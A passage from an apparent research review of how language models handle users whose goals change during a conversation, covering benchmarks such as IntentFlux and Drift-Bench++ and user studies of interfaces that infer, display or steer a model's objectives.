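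Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's score in its better runs on an instruction (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, a gap of around 30 points remained even with the least random settings for both the model and the simulated user.

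Laban and colleagues attribute the loss to four behaviours. Above all, models propose a complete answer too early and fill the gaps with assumptions. They then rely too heavily on their earlier wrong answers, which makes later answers bloated. They also give too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. Finally, they write long replies whose extra assumptions distract from what the user said.

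Training that scores single replies discourages questions, so one would expect it to produce early answering. The other behaviours suggest that a default objective can keep affecting a conversation after the first reply. If a model answers "Give feedback on this draft" with its usual mixture of advice, that advice stays in the conversation, and the model may keep building on it after the writer explains that she wants her argument tested.

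Few people reveal one fact per message, and the researchers accept that this setup can seem unrealistic and adversarial. They therefore split 31 of the instructions into two to eight pieces, and the two GPT-4o models became unreliable with only two pieces. The strongest models in the main study, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others.

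### Building a changing goal backwards

The user in those conversations only adds details, so every message is a reveal. A test published by Tack and colleagues in July 2026 also includes revisions, which change a detail, and switches, which change the task.

Tack and colleagues simulate changing goals by working backwards from a task with a known answer. They put this task at the end of the conversation and have a language model invent a plausible history that leads to it, so no one has to work out the right answer for the final goal. In a revision, the user replaces an earlier value that the model invented. In a switch, the user moves to the final task from an invented one that shares some of its details. In a reveal, the user gives the task's real details over several messages, so the model doesn't need to invent anything.

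In the snowball problem, the user might first ask how many snowballs Jay can make in two hours, then how long he needs to make 40, and then raise 40 to 60. By the last message, the user's goal matches the original problem, so the original answer is still correct. A scheduler makes sure the user finishes describing one task before switching to another and corrects every invented value before the conversation ends. Fixed phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention" introduce the changes.

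The main test includes two reveals, two revisions and two switches, spread over seven user messages. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model got right, first with the whole task in one message and then with the six changes.

| Model | Maths (GSM8K) | Database queries (BIRD-SQL) | Search (BrowseComp+) | Software repair (SWE-Bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
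| GPT 5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
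| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

The maths results are the most consistent. Every model solves these primary-school problems almost perfectly in one message, yet each lost between 16 and 22 percentage points. The software results are much less reliable because there were only 50 tasks, so GPT 5.5's fall from 86% to 80% is a difference of three tasks.

The three zeros in the last column don't show that the models misunderstood every user, because several models, including GPT 5.1, ran out of tool calls before they finished. Most models could make up to 100 calls per turn, such as opening a file or running a test. Fewer than 4% of calls ran or edited code, and the rest searched and read files. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 were allowed 200 because they reached the limit more readily, which may help explain why DeepSeek lost nothing. A model that keeps searching until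 it runs out of calls has still failed the user, but for a different reason than following an old goal.

### Why switches do the most harm

Tack and colleagues also tested each kind of change separately. These are the results for GPT 5.5, in per cent:

| Changes | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two reveals | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
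| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All six | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Revisions on their own made little difference. In maths and database queries, task switches lowered scores the most, and GPT 5.1's software repair score fell from 72% to zero when switches were included. In search, by contrast, GPT 5.5 lost 19 points when the user revealed details gradually and only three when she switched tasks.

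The researchers suggest that a switch is harder because the model has to disregard more of the earlier conversation while keeping the details that still apply. To test this, they asked GPT 5.1 after each turn of the maths conversations what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time in conversations with two reveals and 96% with two revisions, but only 82% with two switches. Models also did worse when more reveals or revisions followed a switch than when the conversation ended right after the switch. They could often identify the new task but had trouble combining older details with newer ones.

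Some of these errors may come from ambiguity in the conversations. When someone moves from one snowball question to another, it isn't always clear whether the melting still applies, and a careful person might also get it wrong. Testing people on the same conversations would show how much of the drop in performance comes from this ambiguity.

### When outdated requirements pile up

IntentFlux, a benchmark published in September 2026, focuses on stale information, which is anything the user said and later replaced or withdrew. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) represent a goal as a set of short requirements that the user can add to, delete from or replace. Information becomes stale when the user replaces a value, for example by asking for a program in one language and then another, or drops a constraint she added earlier. The researchers keep a dropped constraint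 in the test only if obeying it would change the grade, so a model that ignores the withdrawal scores lower.

The results include a mean score, which gives partial credit (for instance, to a summary that covers half of the right points), and a full-credit rate, which is the share of tasks with a perfect score. On a fixed set of 125 tasks, the full-credit rates of eight models ranged from 58% to 64% when the user stated the final goal in one message. They fell to between 29% and 45% in the conversations with the fewest changes, and to between 18% and 26% in those with the most.

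The full-credit rate understates the models' ability because 42 of the tasks ask for captions or summaries, where a perfect score is nearly impossible, and Gemini 3.5 Flash never got one. On the other 83 tasks, it got 79 right when the final goal was given in one message and 33 in the hardest conversations.

To check whether conversation length alone lowers scores, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-122B all the final requirements in the first message, followed by messages confirming that nothing had changed. These conversations had as many turns as the ones with changes, and the user's messages were of similar length. The model's mean score was 0.734, close to the 0.778 it scored with a single message and well above the 0.469 it scored when the requirements changed.

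Length therefore explains little of the loss overall, but stale information doesn't explain all of the 0.265 gap. The model also had every requirement from the start in the comparison conversations, whereas the requirements arrived gradually in the ones with changes. Laban and colleagues had already found that gradual disclosure alone can lower performance. The 21 maths problems showed a different pattern from the rest. Their score fell from 0.952 to 0.667 in the long conversations without changes and was also 0.667 in those with changes. The researchers attribute the drop without changes to the model committing to an answer too early.

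### Why revisions look harmless in one test and costly in another

Two revisions lowered GPT 5.5's score by two to four percentage points on three of Tack and colleagues' four tasks, and its score on the fourth rose. In IntentFlux, the full-credit rate of the closely related GPT-5.4 fell from 61% to 22% in the hardest conversations.

The difference most likely comes from the amount of stale information. Tack and colleagues' revision-only conversations have three user messages and two replaced details. In a larger IntentFlux run with 627 tasks, conversations averaged 13 turns at the easiest level and 37 at the hardest, and users both replaced values and withdrew constraints.

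Both studies contain some evidence for this explanation. In the larger IntentFlux run, Gemini 3.5 Flash's mean score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the researchers raised the limits on replaced values and withdrawn constraints from one to five. When Tack and colleagues increased the number of revisions in their maths conversations, accuracy gradually fell for all four models. But neither study recreated the other's conditions, and they differ in more than the amount of stale information. IntentFlux mixes its replacements with gradual disclosure, and each user ends with a neutral request for the answer, while Tack and colleagues' user flags every change with a stock phrase.

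A direct test would vary the number of replaced details from two to 20 on the same set of tasks, while keeping conversation length and the pace of disclosure fixed. Until someone runs this test, the results suggest that current models can usually handle one or two corrections but have more trouble over a long session in which the user keeps changing her mind. A writer who asks for "typos only" and later for a shorter draft will probably get what she wants. If she has also tried and dropped two structures, a different journal and a change of tone, a requirement she has abandoned is more likely to affect the result.

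### Reminders and lists of current requirements

Repeating earlier instructions only partly reverses the drop in GPT-4o's performance when a user gives a task in pieces. In Laban and colleagues' tests on four tasks, the model scored 93.0 with the whole instruction in one message and 59.1 when the instruction was split across several. A final message restating all the pieces raised the second score to 76.6, but this isn't practical because there's no way to tell in advance which message will be the last. Repeating all the earlier pieces in every message, which a real system could do, raised the score from 59.1 to only 65.3.

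Tack and colleagues tested two kinds of reminder with GPT 5.5 on database queries. Instructing the model at every turn to reread the conversation carefully helped somewhat. When the user had switched goals, restating the current goal raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the whole task came in one message. The simulator could supply this perfect reminder because it already had the goal, but a deployed assistant would have to work out the goal from the conversation.

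StateForge, which Zhang, Cao and colleagues built alongside IntentFlux, tries to keep track of which user requirements still apply. After each user message, a separate model called a tracker updates a list of active requirements. When the user replaces or withdraws a requirement, the tracker deletes it, along with any conclusions that depended on it. For example, if a user first wants a program for phones and then wants it for desktops, the tracker should also delete the decision to use large buttons. StateForge places the updated list in the answering model's input, between the earlier conversation and the user's new message. It also checks the format of the final answer and can make the model try again.

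The researchers tested it with Qwen3.5-122B on the 125 tasks, at the middle level of difficulty:

| What the model received | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.367 |
| The conversation, with a rolling summary of older messages | 0.354 |
| The conversation, with older messages compacted in two phases | 0.392 |
| The conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation and the true list | 0.549 |
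| The final goal in one message | 0.778 |

The full-credit rate rose from 26% to 37% with StateForge. Ordinary summaries helped little, probably because a summary can keep both an old value and its replacement, leaving the model to decide which applies. These figures are comparable only with each other, because the score of 0.469 in the length test came from a separate run.

It's less clear that the list causes the improvement. StateForge uses extra model calls, and in another run the researchers compared it with two simpler recaps that used the same number of calls and amount of text. StateForge scored 0.428 and the recaps scored 0.403 and 0.441, differences too small to separate from chance with 125 tasks. So a plain restatement of what the user wants may work just as well.

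Even with the true list, the model scored well below its result for a single message. An accurate record of the goal isn't enough, because the old requests and abandoned answers are still in the conversation and seem to interfere. So a user whose session has become tangled may do better to open a new conversation and state her final requirements in one message, which is close to what the last row of the table measures.

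Restating the goal in the same conversation may help too. In 100 tasks where Qwen3.5-122B had to act in simulated services such as food delivery, its mean score was 0.697 when one message gave the whole goal and 0.594 when the goal changed. When the simulated user closed by restating the final goal in full, the score rose to 0.720. The model earned full credit on 19% of tasks in all three cases, so the restatement improved partial results but not the number of tasks completed.

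Keeping the list doesn't require a large model. A tracker with 9 billion parameters performed about as well as one with 122 billion, although an untrained tracker with 2 billion did much worse. The researchers also trained a 35-billion-parameter model to track changes itself as part of its reasoning, without a separate tracker. Its mean score on conversations with changes rose from 0.296 to 0.461, while its score on single messages fell from 0.745 to 0.718.

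### Changes that the user doesn't announce

In both of these benchmarks, the user tells the model about every change, but real users may not. A writer might ask an assistant to fix only typos, notice while answering its questions that the draft is too long, and not mention this until she sees the result. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Drift-Bench++, a benchmark built around changes like this. Its simulated users also begin with a faulty request, which may leave out a requirement, rest on a false assumption or use an ambiguous word. When their goal changes, they give later answers that fit the new goal but don't say that it has changed.

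Each user has a limited patience budget, so the assistant can't keep asking questions. A typical user starts with 10 points. A clarifying question uses two points and a rejected proposal uses four, while searching a catalogue or looking up an order uses none. The assistant can ask three questions and survive one rejection, or ask five questions and then make one final attempt. Earlier calculations of the value of asking subtracted a penalty for each question, but here an assistant that uses its points badly loses the chance to ask more questions.

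When the simulated user's patience falls to a set level, their goal changes 60% of the time. A relevant question from the assistant can also prompt the user to reconsider, which imitates the finding that people partly form preferences when asked about them. Questions can make a change happen earlier but can't raise the maximum number of changes, so the test doesn't penalise assistants for asking.

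These settings vary across five personas adapted from a psychological measure of decision-making styles. The "rational" user has a 20% chance of reconsidering after a relevant question. The "dependent" user has an 80% chance and gives two details per answer instead of one. The "avoidant" user has only eight points of patience and declines to answer half the time.

The simulations use adapted versions of three existing tests. In WebShop, the model has to find and buy a product. In the other two, it handles customer requests, one for a shop and the other for an airline. The table shows results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the rational user, averaged over three runs. The WebShop figures are mean scores out of 100, with partial credit, and the others are percentages of tasks completed.

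| Approach | WebShop | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 52.5 | 49.9 | 46.6 |
| Questions in the model's own words | 54.8 | 67.6 | 55.3 |
| Questions, plus a running record of the goal | 56.3 | 69.2 | 57.7 |
| Best approach in each test | 58.0 | 71.6 | 59.5 |

Asking helped most in retail service, where a wrong guess can cancel or exchange the wrong item. The advantage was even larger in retail conversations where a change had altered the right answer, and there asking raised the share of tasks completed from 33% to 56%. But one method of asking, which represents uncertainty about the request as a graph, scored 45.6 on WebShop, lower than asking nothing.

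The running record resembles StateForge's list. It stores requirements that the evidence supports, questions still open, and details that newer information has overturned. Adding it to ordinary questioning raised scores by only 1.5 to 2.4 points, and in the airline test, scores varied by more than that from run to run. A record can't contain what the user never mentioned, which may be why it helps less here than in IntentFlux. With ordinary questions, the model learned every hidden requirement in only 34% of WebShop conversations, and the best method did so in 48%.

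Drift-Bench++ also checks whether a failed answer would have been right for the user's previous goal. On WebShop, fewer than 10% of the failed answers after a change fit the previous goal, whichever method the model used. Zhang, Cao and colleagues read failed IntentFlux conversations and found that models often correctly left out deleted requirements but made other mistakes, such as putting a new value in the wrong field. Carrying out the old request seems to be a small part of the problem. More often, the model ends up with a mixture that fits neither goal, or never fully understood the first one.

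To see whether such problems occur outside simulations, Zhang, Chao and colleagues examined 16,596 sessions from ten weeks of use of an unnamed commercial agent platform. Among sessions on which two judges agreed, 23.7% showed a mismatch between what the user asked for and what the platform recorded as their intent. These mismatched sessions included every category of faulty request and goal change in the benchmark. They also involved more tool calls and received lower scores, though difficult tasks could cause both the mismatches and the low scores. These results support the benchmark's categories, but they don't show that real users have about 10 points of patience or how often they change their minds without saying so. The company's data is private, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

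### Whether drift keeps growing

If each turn moved a model a little further from the user's goal, long conversations would be hopeless. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift tends to level off instead. They measured it as the difference between the next-word probabilities of a smaller open model and those of GPT-4.1, which also received the user's original goal. The measure, called KL divergence, is 0 when the two models agree exactly. They then fitted a straight line to the way this difference, D, changed from one turn to the next:

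change in D = a + b × D

If b is negative, D moves towards −a/b and stays near it. If a is 4 and b is −0.2, for example, that level is 20, so D would rise from 10 to 12 in one turn, or fall from 30 to 28. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers estimated a level of 20.4. Reminders of the goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered it to 17.6.

This is consistent with the evidence that more changes lead to more errors, because the user's goal never changed in these experiments. Drift could level off between changes and rise again with each new one. The evidence for levelling off is limited, since noise alone can produce a negative b when an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one. A stable difference from GPT-4.1 may also still be large.

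One of the two experiments also treats the user's first instructions as the goal throughout. The user first asks for a formal academic tone, then for something "more conversational". By the definitions used here, the second request is a revision, so a model that becomes less formal may be doing what the user now wants.

The other experiment measured drift in simulated customers, not in the assistants serving them. A language model playing a customer can stray from its assigned goal, and an assistant may then score lower for following what the customer actually said.

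### What simulated users cannot show

The more recent benchmarks reduce this risk by setting the user's goal outside the language model. In IntentFlux and Drift-Bench++, a program decides what the user wants and when that changes, and the language model mostly puts those decisions into words. Tack and colleagues mainly use templates. In a sample of 100 IntentFlux messages, 96% expressed the scheduled change accurately. An audit recovered the intended final goal in 95% of the 125 test cases, so most of the conversations have a clear right answer.

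A simulated user can send accurate messages and still be unrealistic. Real people often work out what they want by reading a reply, but a simulated user's goal comes from a schedule or a prepared list. Even in Drift-Bench++, where a question can trigger a change, the program draws the new goal at random from the options it allows. By contrast, the writer wanted a shorter draft because she noticed while reading that her third section repeated the second. None of these tests measures whether an assistant can help someone discover what they want in this way.

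The scripts can also bias the scores in either direction. Tack and colleagues' templates don't react to the model's replies, whereas a person who saw the model answer the wrong question would probably object, and the model might recover. Laban and colleagues argue that their results probably understate the real problem, because their conversations always end with enough information to solve the task and their users never wander off topic. It isn't known which effect is larger, and this may depend on the kind of work.

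The benchmarks also don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. They measure what happens after a preset number of changes, and the coding logs suggest that complete changes of direction are much less common than corrections. Most of the tasks also have answers that a program can check, unlike feedback on a draft, so the losses for the three writers could be larger or smaller.

Tack and colleagues' newest models included GPT 5.5 and Kimi K2.6, and the IntentFlux comparison included Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4. Developers have since released newer flagship models that neither paper covers, so it isn't known whether those lose as much performance when the goal changes. Results for the three OpenAI models that Tack and colleagues tested were mixed. From GPT 5.1 to GPT 5.5, accuracy after six changes rose from 34% to 57% in search and from 66% to 71% in database queries,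 but fell from 82.0% to 80.5% in maths.

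## User studies: objectives that people can see and edit

In the simulated conversations, the user couldn't see which goal the model was working towards, so she could only find a mistake by reading the answer. An interface could show her the system's objective and let her correct it. This only helps if the system infers sensible objectives and people bother to fix the wrong ones, and simulated users can't show whether either condition holds. Lam and colleagues, who developed just-in-time objectives, ran the most detailed tests with real people.

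### From a screenshot to an objective

The method starts with a snapshot of the user's work, such as a screenshot, some text or an attached file. A model that can read both text and images then infers what the user is trying to do. Its instructions have it reason in steps:

1. Identify the application, and whether the person is writing, reading or commenting.
2. Work out the genre and how finished the work is, and list what people usually want at that stage.
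3. Consider the audience, picture an ideal version of the work, and look for what is missing.
4. Imagine how the user would react to different kinds of help, such as a grammar checker or advice on structure.

The model updates its guesses after each step and writes the most important ones as objectives. Each objective has a short name, a description of one or two sentences, and a weight from 1 to 10 for its estimated importance to the user. For Mary, a fictional researcher in the paper, the candidates include "Enhance technical clarity" with a weight of 9 and "Strengthen evaluation presentation" with a weight of 8. The system uses the objective with the highest weight unless she picks another.

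The system puts the chosen objective into two prompts. The generating prompt tells the model what its output should achieve, and the scoring prompt gives a second model a standard for rating each candidate output from 0 to 1, so the system can keep the best. When Mary has a model score feedback for general quality and rigour, many of the candidates get similarly high scores. If she uses "Strengthen the narrative argument" as the standard instead, feedback that only mentions the importance of narrative scores lower than feedback with concrete strategies. The scoring step acts as a reward model, but its standard comes from one person's current task instead of many people's pooled preferences.

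Lam and colleagues built the method into Poppins, a browser extension with two modes. Poppins-experts invents advisers to suit the objective, such as a "Technical Writing Specialist", collects background material for them from the web, and gives feedback, ideas or line edits from their points of view. Poppins-tools designs and codes a small interactive program, such as one for arranging the parts of a system in a diagram. In both modes, users can select a different objective and edit, add or delete objectives. They can do the same with the advisers and tool designs.

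Edits could also help developers, because they are more informative than a thumbs-down. If a writer replaces "Strengthen the narrative argument" with "Proofread only", the system inferred the wrong goal. If she keeps the objective but dislikes the feedback, the system probably inferred her goal correctly but gave poor feedback.

The method can only infer goals that leave some trace in the snapshot. Of the three writers who asked for feedback on a draft, the one writing in a second language might get the right objective, because her grammar mistakes are on the page. Another writer faces a hostile seminar, but the draft probably doesn't show that. A snapshot also captures a single moment. Mary has to run the system again to get a new objective when she moves from her text to a diagram, whereas StateForge updates its list of requirements after every message. Lam and colleagues suggest using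 longer histories and giving recent goals more weight, but warn that longer histories would also contain more noise and contradictory evidence.

### The teaching-assistant handbook

One participant submitted a screenshot of a draft handbook for training teaching assistants (TAs). The draft had an unresolved comment about clarifying the TA's role. The system inferred the objective "Enhance TA role description" from the screenshot. The table compares what the same model produced with and without this objective.

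| Output | Without an inferred objective | With the inferred objective |
|---|---|---|
| Tool design | Helps TAs understand different course options | Expands the description of a TA's duties with examples of professional behaviour |
| Feedback | Suggests teaching strategies to add | Suggests specific examples to add to the TA role |
| Adviser | A first-time TA | An experienced TA |

All six outputs suit a TA handbook, but only those in the last column deal with the open comment. Lam and colleagues use the case to distinguish output that fits a user's context from output that advances her goal.

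It is also an easy case, because the comment practically stated the goal. Inferring the goal from a draft with no comments would be a harder test.

### Comparisons on people's own tasks

Two studies tested the method on a wider range of work. In the first, 14 people captured their browser windows over three days, and a script chose five captures from each person, 70 in all, favouring varied tasks that seemed suited to AI help and were understandable from the capture. In the second, 205 people recruited online each uploaded two screenshots of moments when they might want help from AI, which gave 410 contexts.

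Participants rated an inferred objective and then chose between paired outputs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 generated both outputs in a pair from the same screenshot and basic prompt, but only one prompt also included an objective.

| Result | 14 people | 205 people |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the top objective accurate or very accurate | 75.0% | 76.6% |
| Rated the top objective useful or very useful | 75.0% | 79.8% |
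| Preferred the adviser generated with an objective | 85.7% | 70.5% |
| Preferred the tool design generated with an objective | 73.2% | 66.3% |
| Preferred the feedback generated with an objective | 71.4% | 66.1% |

If the objective made no difference, people would choose each output about half the time, so the advantage is clear in both studies. In the larger study, however, people still preferred the ordinary feedback in about a third of cases. The first study's win rates are based on 56 contexts instead of the full 70, because participants made these comparisons for only four of their five captures.

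People who were brainstorming or doing a simple task often preferred the tool designs produced without an objective. The ordinary prompt tended to produce low-effort aids such as a "character voice generator", while the prompt with an objective tended to produce designs such as a "character development framework". Inferring a goal can therefore lead to more ambitious help than the user wants. Lam and colleagues found no similar pattern for feedback, where preferences may depend more on the person than on the task.

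The researchers also tested the scoring step separately. They generated 1, 10 or 100 candidates with the objective, had the scoring model choose the best from each set, and asked participants to compare the winners. The best of 100 won 75.0% of its comparisons in the small study but only 57.6% in the large one, so scoring many candidates seems to add a modest benefit. In a follow-up analysis, a general judge of quality often chose different candidates from the scorer that used the objective (kappa = 0.34). The objective therefore changes which candidate wins, but participants never compared the scorer's choices with the general judge's, so the analysis doesn't show that people would prefer the scorer's.

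### Why 97.8% is not an accuracy rate

Participants in the larger study also chose their most important goal for each task. They could pick one of three inferred objectives, listed in random order, or write their own. In 97.8% of cases, they picked an inferred one.

Lam and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the system was right 97.8% of the time, because clicking an option takes less effort than writing one. The question also asked people to choose an option, not to say whether any was correct. A participant whose real goal was missing could settle for the closest match, and that choice would look the same as a perfect inference. The accuracy ratings are a more direct measure, and about a quarter of the top objectives were rated below "accurate".

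Of the three objectives, participants picked the one with the highest weight in 42.9% of cases, the next in 29.5% and the last in 25.4%. If the weights were meaningless, each objective would have received about a third of the choices, so the weights contain some information about what people care about. But a system that acted on its top guess without asking would have missed the user's first choice 57% of the time. That is a good reason to show users the list, although the top guess can still be useful when it isn't the first choice, since people can have several goals at once.

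The list may also have influenced the answers. One lab participant said that Poppins offered a goal they needed, but "I just didn't know until I saw it". The system may have put an existing goal into words, or the participant may have adopted the goal after reading it. Research on constructed preferences and criteria drift makes the second explanation plausible. To separate the two, researchers could ask half the participants to write down their goal before seeing the list, then check how often those goals match an option.

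### What else could explain the preference

A system that infers an objective first reasons about the audience, the stage of the work and what is missing, while the baseline goes straight from the screenshot to the output. Some of the improvement might come from this extra reasoning and not from having a stated objective. A fairer baseline would follow the same reasoning steps without choosing a goal. Researchers could also give the model an objective inferred for someone else's similar task. If people still preferred that output to the original baseline's, it would suggest that they like specific output whether or not it fits their goal.

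This matters more for newer assistants, which often reason before they reply and may already do some of this analysis unprompted. Claude Sonnet 3.7 dates from early 2025, so the advantage over a current assistant could be smaller. Newer models might also infer goals more accurately, which would make the advantage larger.

In the larger study, the system built its outputs from the goal the participant had just selected, while the baseline, as the paper describes it, never received that choice. The win rates of 66% to 71% therefore reflect both automatic inference and the participant's choice among three suggested goals. Asking users to choose may be a good way to design an assistant, since it takes them little effort. But the choice can't explain the whole advantage, because win rates were higher in the smaller study, where participants only rated the top objective.

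Finally, participants in both studies answered survey questions about the goal before questions about the outputs. Someone who has just read and rated "Enhance TA role description" may look for output that matches it. Showing half the participants the outputs first would reveal whether the order matters.

### Seventeen lab sessions

The third study took place in person, with 17 university students who used language models regularly. Each brought a piece of their own writing, such as a short story, a scholarship application or a manga translation. They tried an ordinary chat interface and Poppins-experts in random order, then used Poppins-tools. The table shows average ratings on a scale from −3 to +3.

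| Rating | Ordinary chat | Poppins-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| User control | 1.18 | 1.53 |
| Usefulness | 1.65 | 1.88 |
| Relevance | 2.18 | 2.29 |

Poppins-experts scored higher on every rating, but only the difference in overall quality was statistically significant (z = −1.75), and only in a one-sided test, which tests only for an improvement. The p-value was about 0.04 in that test, below the usual threshold of 0.05, but about 0.08 in a two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction.

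A one-sided test is easier to justify if researchers commit to it in advance. Lam and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory and say they hadn't designed the study for statistical comparisons. They also compared four ratings, which raises the chance that at least one would appear significant by chance. The result is a reason to run a larger study, but it is weak evidence by itself.

Even a clear difference wouldn't show that the objective caused it, because Poppins-experts also adds advisers and background material from the web. Participants credited the advisers with making the feedback more specific. One liked seeing which perspective each opinion came from, while another objected that the system attributed words to an expert who had never said them. Poppins-tools also uses inferred objectives, but only 58.8% of participants rated its output good or very good, compared with 64.7%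 for ordinary chat and 88.2% for Poppins-experts. Of the 17 students, 11 preferred the advisers and six preferred the tools, so a well-chosen objective doesn't help much if the output takes a form the user doesn't want.

The interviews are better evidence of what people gained. One student normally used language models only for tasks they could explain clearly, and another said they could think about what kind of feedback they wanted instead of how to word a prompt. Everyone rated the inferred objective as at least somewhat relevant. These comments suggest that proposing objectives can help users who find it hard to start, even if the final feedback is only slightly better.

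### Controls that people hesitated to use

About 71% of the students felt they had sufficient control with Poppins-experts, compared with 53% for ordinary chat. Yet they were often reluctant to change anything. Some hovered over part of the interface, or said aloud that they wanted a different tool, but then left the interface as it was. At least one student used the controls to add a "Radical Localization Expert" to the advisers for a manga translation.

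Lam and colleagues think the effort may have discouraged people. Changing a detail takes several clicks, and inferring and applying an objective takes one to three minutes, much longer than a chat reply. They therefore recommend the method only when a better result is worth the wait. They also noticed users quickly confirmed an objective unless it was obviously wrong.

This habit risks steering people, for example towards goals the model can easily help with, or towards goals that produce a document rather than ones that call for private reflection. Lam and colleagues reply that assistants already follow hidden and possibly biased objectives, so their method exposes an existing problem and lets people override those objectives.

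That reply is convincing when the comparison is with a hidden default, because a user can't correct an objective she can't see. But a specific suggestion can also influence her. A writer could adopt "Strengthen the narrative argument" as her goal simply because it was the first clear one she read, whereas a generic mix of advice would leave her goal as vague as it was. The researchers suggest that the system sometimes pause so that users can write their own objectives, or ask for their broader aims and use these to guide its inferences.

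They note that participants agreed to every capture, but users of a product that monitored a whole browser or computer might not. They call for ways to pause recording and clear the history, and for filters on what the system captures and stores. They argue that highly customisable systems should exist for people who want them, but that simpler versions could reduce effort by letting users edit only the objective or choose from a few tested formats. They concede that developers still decide what kind of help a system gives. For example, a student who wants written comments will still get an interactive program from Poppins-tools, even after editing the objective.

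### Sliders for a single preference

A slider takes less effort to adjust than a written objective. Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Chatbots*, built one using activation steering, which changes a model's internal calculations while it writes. At each layer of the model, the text so far corresponds to a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers collect examples of opposite preferences, such as replies for people who want luxury and people on a budget, and train a simple classifier to tell their activations apart. This gives a direction v that runs from one preference to the other. To steer the model, they change its activations h to

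h + d × v

where d is the strength of the preference. A positive d gives more luxurious suggestions and a negative d gives cheaper ones. Very strong steering damages the text, so the slider covers only a range that the model can handle.

The researchers compared three steerable chatbots with one controlled by ordinary prompting. One steerable chatbot had a slider for steering strength that users could move at any time. Another asked users to choose between pairs of replies before the conversation and calculated the strength from their choices. The third adjusted the strength automatically when a user sounded dissatisfied and displayed it as a percentage. Fourteen people rated their own preferences on a scale from 1 to 10, then used all four chatbots to plan things like gifts and restaurant visits.

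| Chatbot | Correlation between the user's stated preference and the replies |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 0.11 |
| Slider | 0.46 |
| Choices before the conversation | 0.59 |
| Automatic adjustment | 0.26 |

The correlations for the slider and the advance choices were statistically significant, but the best result may not come from steering. In conversations with the chatbot that used advance choices, steering strength had almost no correlation with the replies (0.04). In one case, the choices set the chatbot to favour cheap gifts, and the user had to keep asking for more luxurious ones. Some of the match therefore probably came from users correcting the chatbot in words.

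Participants used the slider. One moved it towards luxury to get more expensive gift ideas without mentioning price in the conversation. But the researchers had explained the slider beforehand and chosen tasks that suited it, so the study doesn't show whether people would look for such a control on their own.

Despite the closer match, the steerable chatbots didn't score significantly higher than ordinary prompting for satisfaction, perceived control or likelihood of future use. They scored higher only for how well people expected them to remember preferences. With 14 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Six participants preferred the slider, five the automatic adjustment and three the advance choices. Some wanted to be in charge, while others preferred to talk and let the system adapt. Bo and colleagues describe their baseline as relatively weak because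 it was a small model with no help for writing prompts.

A slider is also less flexible than a written objective, because the developer has to choose its two ends in advance. A slider between "argument" and "grammar" might help two of the three writers, but it couldn't express "the third section repeats the second". Even simple labels can be unclear, and one participant pointed out that a chatbot and its user may understand the same preference differently.

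A customisation panel could combine several such settings. Thu and Kocaballi showed six people a mock-up of ChatGPT with a panel for length, tone and randomness. The participants followed detailed instructions to write an email, and the mock-up couldn't produce real replies, so the test doesn't show whether they would have changed the settings on their own.

### Previewing a custom chatbot's traits

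An interface can predict how users' instructions will affect a trait instead of letting them adjust it directly. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, did this for people writing a system prompt, the instructions that define a custom chatbot. Like Bo and colleagues, they found directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits, but they measured where a prompt falls along each direction instead of pushing the model along it. A circular chart showed users the predicted strength of 16 traits, such as empathetic, honest and sycophantic (inclined to flatter). Users couldn't edit these predictions, so to change a trait they had to rewrite the prompt and generate a new chart.

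Eighty people each designed a chatbot for emotional support, and about half of them saw a chart predicting how strongly it would show each trait. Before the chart was shown, everyone guessed which traits their prompt would produce. Their guesses differed significantly from the chart's predictions for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. People expected more empathy and honesty than the chart predicted, and less sycophancy. The chart captured some traits much better than others, and the researchers warn that converting between rating scales may have exaggerated the errors. Still, the results suggest that people have trouble predicting what their own instructions will do.

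People liked the chart, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. But they didn't revise their prompts more often than people who hadn't seen it, writing 1.64 different prompts on average compared with 1.58. The two groups' finished chatbots had similar predicted traits. The chart also didn't make people more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

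At the end, people who saw the chart reported more trust in their chatbot than people who didn't (5.60 versus 5.13 out of 7). The chart may not have caused this difference, because the group that saw it had reported somewhat more trust at the start, and the change in trust didn't differ significantly between the groups. If the chart does increase trust, that could be a drawback unless the chart also helps people notice or fix problems.

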